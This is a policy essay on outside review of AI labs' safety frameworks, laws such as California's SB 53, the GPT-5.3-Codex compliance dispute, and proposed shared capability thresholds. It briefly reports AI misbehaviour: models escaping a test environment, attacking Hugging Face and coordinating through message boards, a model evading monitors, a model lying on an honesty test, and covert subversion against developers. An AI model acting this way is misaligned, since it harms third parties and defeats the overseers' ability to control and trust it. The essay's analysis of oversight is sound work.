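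Dividing the work makes the shortage less severe. Anthropic lets different organisations review different parts of a Risk Report, as long as someone reviews every part. A reviewer can also examine a company's method without repeating its experiments. When OpenAI studied whether attackers could retrain its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be dangerous, it asked outsiders to criticise its tests because few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to run their own. It changed the tests in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This kind of review costs less, but it depends on the company reporting its results honestly.

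More organisations will take up outside review if they expect steady work. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could encourage this by committing to work with such organisations. A company that cites the shortage of outside reviewers as a reason for reviewing itself, but makes no such commitment, helps to prolong the shortage.

Secrecy is a legitimate concern because a reviewer's computer could leak model weights or instructions for an attack. Having reviewers work on site with the company's own equipment deals with much of this risk, so security is a stronger reason to control where reviewers work than to limit what they see. Publication needs separate rules. The company should be allowed to remove only listed kinds of information, and it should have to mark every removal and let the reviewer state whether it affects the conclusions. The full version should go to a body that can act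 on it, which is one of the best features of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce.

### Delay and the power to stop

Thorough reviews take longer than companies usually wait. If a four-month assessment of Astra had begun when OpenAI first reported a possible Critical capability, it would have ended about three months after the launch.

Starting the review earlier solves part of the problem, because an embedded assessor can examine training, monitoring and internal use while the company is still building a model. Only the final version's results then remain to be checked. A deadline can address the rest. The company might have to wait 30 days after the reviewer receives everything on an agreed list, and could then proceed if the reviewer had raised no objection. A company that delivered the material late would only delay itself, and a reviewer couldn't block a model by never finishing.

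Reviewers with a full veto may be too cautious, because the public will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits lost when they hold back a safe one. They also answer to nobody outside their own organisation.

A temporary hold would give outside reviewers less power than a veto but could still change a decision. The reviewer could stop a release for 30 days. The release would then go ahead unless OpenAI's committee, or Anthropic's trustees if they had the authority, confirmed the objection in writing. If a month's delay costs $50 million and the reviewer raises a false alarm in one launch out of ten, false alarms cost an average of $5 million per launch. That is substantial, but small compared with the harms these companies' frameworks describe.

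### When the review becomes the cover

A review can make after-the-fact cover more convincing. Suppose a company asks an outsider to check only whether it ran its refusal tests correctly. The outsider confirms that it did, and the company truthfully describes the model as "independently assessed" in its launch announcement. Readers will assume that someone checked whether the tests were hard enough and whether the monitors work, but nobody did, and the review could not have stopped the release.

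Anthropic's procedural review could serve as after-the-fact cover if the company cited it as evidence that a model was safe. OpenAI's embedded assessments could too, if OpenAI announced that it had used four independent assessors without explaining that one worked mainly for its own researchers and that none could delay the launch.

An outside review is harder to use as after-the-fact cover if it tests a definite claim. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI defined a safety claim as an assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion (covert work against their developers' intentions) during internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would refute it.

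OpenAI has not announced what it would do if Apollo refuted a claim. It could promise beforehand to hold back the model until the Safety and Security Committee had explained in writing why release was still acceptable. Apollo still couldn't stop a launch on its own, but someone with that power would have to decide and give reasons.

OpenAI's September principles give companies time to fix what assessors find before the public hears about it. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if a company may launch during the waiting period, customers will start using the model before they learn of the problem. By launch day, the reviewer should be free to say publicly at least that an unresolved finding exists and how serious it is.

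Reviewers can also protect their own reputations. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Both could require any launch announcement that mentions their work to include their own summary of it, including what they were not allowed to examine.

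## Laws and shared rules that hold companies to their text

Most outside reviewers have only the powers that a company gives them. A law can let someone punish a company for breaking its commitments even if the company objects. The first laws of this kind let companies write their own safety frameworks but require them to follow what they have written.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to companies that train the most computing-intensive models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.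 OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets a higher threshold, starting at thousands of people.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't set any thresholds or require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

A company can be fined for failing to follow its framework, and also for making a materially misleading statement about whether it did. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but failing to follow the framework has no such exemption. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework may therefore not be liable for what it said about its compliance but still be liable for the breach.

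Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The attorney general can get evidence that outsiders lack, because companies must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years and may not punish safety staff who report violations.

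A company can still change its framework at any time. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so the public may not see the explanation until after a launch.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

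The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company can break it without breaking any promise of its own.

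| Rule | Who interprets the company's framework | Who may change the framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, then a court | The company, which has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials, then a court | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors from 2028, as well as the state | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office, then the EU's courts | The company, which sends the new version to the AI Office |

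In practice the company interprets the text first, because it has to decide whether to launch. Everyone else can only disagree afterwards.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring safeguards that its own framework required.

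The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, the listed safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use within OpenAI. The row contains no further condition.

The column beside it describes two risks, that attackers could carry out many more cyberattacks and that a model could get round OpenAI's own controls. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

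OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguard. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, was not good enough for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes, so the main question was whether the requirement applied at all.

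OpenAI's reading has some merit. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the same row. In that row, only the risk that mentions autonomy clearly calls for protection against misalignment.

But the framework already covered OpenAI's argument, listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. On that reading, OpenAI should have made its case in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge the evidence and any remaining risk. Instead, OpenAI used the argument to show that it didn't need the report.

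Others read the text as the Midas Project did. Before the dispute, the AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode is not neutral, since a California Assembly committee's analysis lists it, under its earlier name Encode Justice, among SB 53's sponsors. The critics' reading is more natural, but OpenAI's is possible.

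The evidence about autonomy was also weak. By its own account, OpenAI had no robust tests for it. According to the same system card, US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacked autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack unaided. OpenAI treated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule out that level. If it had treated autonomy the same way, instead of assuming it was absent, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

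The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed by December 2026.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI staff later revealed the models had worked together through message boards. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the Critical threshold, and asked whether the company disagreed. These events show why a company might want protection against misalignment before it has a reliable test for autonomy, though they can't show what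 GPT-5.3-Codex was able to do in February.

### Whose reading should prevail

Model Republic, which presents the Midas Project's findings, describes disputes over Google and xAI similar to the one over OpenAI. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google at first relied on its existing risk evaluations. Google later said that it had also run additional ones. In 2025 xAI barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

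In each case the company published a standard and then interpreted it in the way that let the product stay on sale. A legal duty to comply adds little if the company's own interpretation is final.

Contract law has a rule, *contra proferentem*, for unclear wording. If a term still has two reasonable meanings after a court has considered the text, context and purpose, the court chooses the one less favourable to the drafter. Suppose an insurance policy covers "water damage", and the insurer refuses to pay for a flood because it meant only burst pipes. If both readings are reasonable, the customer wins. The insurer could easily have written "burst pipes", and without the rule it could sell cover that looks broad but pay only for a narrow set of claims.

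The same reasons apply to a safety framework. OpenAI wrote the table, had ten months to correct it and gained from the looser meaning. It published its clarification in the report that accompanied the release. Courts refuse to accept late explanations of this kind from government agencies.

However, a framework is not a contract, since the public didn't negotiate or pay for it. Courts also often read punitive laws narrowly, so that people know in advance what is forbidden. OpenAI could argue that it should not be fined under a meaning it never intended. The best reply is that OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, so no one was better placed to know what it required. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours reading the duty to comply as having some force. No court has yet had to decide the question.

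Companies might try to decide for themselves what unclear terms in their frameworks mean. OpenAI's framework already gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, and a company could write a similar rule for every unclear term. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring that a framework be interpreted as a reasonable reader would have understood it when the company published it, unless the company clarified the point before testing the model.

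### How a fine can reward smaller promises

A strict approach to interpretation has the unwelcome side effect of favoring vague commitments over specific ones. Under a law that only enforces companies' own words, a company that promises four weeks of outside testing and carries out three can be fined. A company that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" complies even if it considers testing and does none.

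The $1 million fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a launch. Model Republic notes that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine of that size won't persuade a company to keep a promise that costs it tens of millions of dollars.

The risk of a lawsuit may still persuade a company not to make a safety commitment. A lawsuit brings bad publicity and forces the company to hand over internal documents, so its lawyers have good reason to remove any commitment the law doesn't require. Removing one is easy, since SB 53 requires only a published justification.

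Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this pattern. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Model Republic describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

That is a critic's description, and Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping two documents. Its public Roadmap includes targets it might miss, and a company that can be fined for missing a goal will set easier goals. The law also doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because Karnofsky began pushing for that change months before California passed SB 53.

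SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when it had not, the attorney general could sue, though the good-faith exemption would apply. Anthropic would probably break no rule if it missed a voluntary goal and admitted it. This protects candour but also leaves Anthropic free to abandon the goal.

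### Minimum content

A law can reduce the reward for promising less by requiring companies' safety frameworks to include certain commitments. If every large developer had to complete four weeks of outside testing, a company would gain nothing by deleting that promise from its framework.

Without such a minimum, audits may achieve little. Model Republic argues that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. The same problem could arise in Illinois from 2028, even if the auditors are fully independent.

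Model Republic reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know the best standards. Anthropic's research tests became nearly useless within about a year, so a statute that named them would already be out of date.

Lawmakers can specify what a safety commitment must contain without setting its thresholds. They could require each framework to state what test result would stop a release, who makes that decision, every exception, and how much notice the company will give before loosening any term. A company could still set an absurdly high threshold, but it would have to publish the number, and critics could challenge it.

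Model Republic suggests leaving technical standards to a specialist body, as the United States does in accounting. A private board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have instead proposed that the government set the outcomes and that licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. If AI companies could choose among those bodies, the bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to withdraw licences from any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

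In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. The $500 million revenue limit largely removes that concern for now, as long as the new duties apply only to companies above it.

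State laws may not last, either. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks in their place.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has also proposed that companies jointly bind themselves to limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. They want to preserve competition, which they credit with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

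*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal with two principles. Companies would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

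To compare models, they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better.

An advantage of perplexity is that different companies can calculate it on the same text. But further training on practical tasks, or better tools, can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore build a more dangerous system while staying within a limit on perplexity.

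Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the danger. OpenAI's Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to, so that threshold may be near or already crossed, depending on how it is defined. Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to any that didn't.

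OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already called for shared principles. By September 2026, OpenAI was also discussing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, which cites The Information. Such a body could eventually check whether companies keep to their commitments.

### Whether common thresholds remove the excuse of competition

Competitive pressure is the main reason companies give for loosening their promises, and many of their employees believe the pressure is real. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

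Suppose two companies have each built a model that crosses a threshold they share, and each must decide whether to wait for better safeguards. The table shows one company's gains, in invented units.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 8 | 2 |
| Company releases | 10 | 4 |

Both companies do better if both wait than if both release. But each gains 2 more by releasing, whatever the other does, and a common threshold with no penalty doesn't change that incentive. A penalty greater than 2 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other does. If only half of breaches are detected, the penalty has to exceed 4. The agreement would therefore depend on the checking and consequences that OpenAI's post leaves unspecified.

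Even a weak agreement on a common threshold would change how a company can defend itself. At present, it can cite a rival's lower standards in general terms. Under the agreement, it would have to claim that a particular rival had broken the rule, which others could check. It could still point to developers that had not joined, especially in other countries. Members might also set the threshold so high that none expected to reach it soon, and then cite the industry standard as proof of care.

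State law could supply some of the missing enforcement. SB 53 already requires frameworks to describe how a company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote a shared threshold into their California frameworks as a firm commitment, the attorney general could sue any of them for ignoring it. But the fine would be at most $1 million per violation, and each company could delete the threshold if it explained the change within 30 days. To prevent such deletions, the companies would have to agree not to abandon or loosen the rule for a model already in training.
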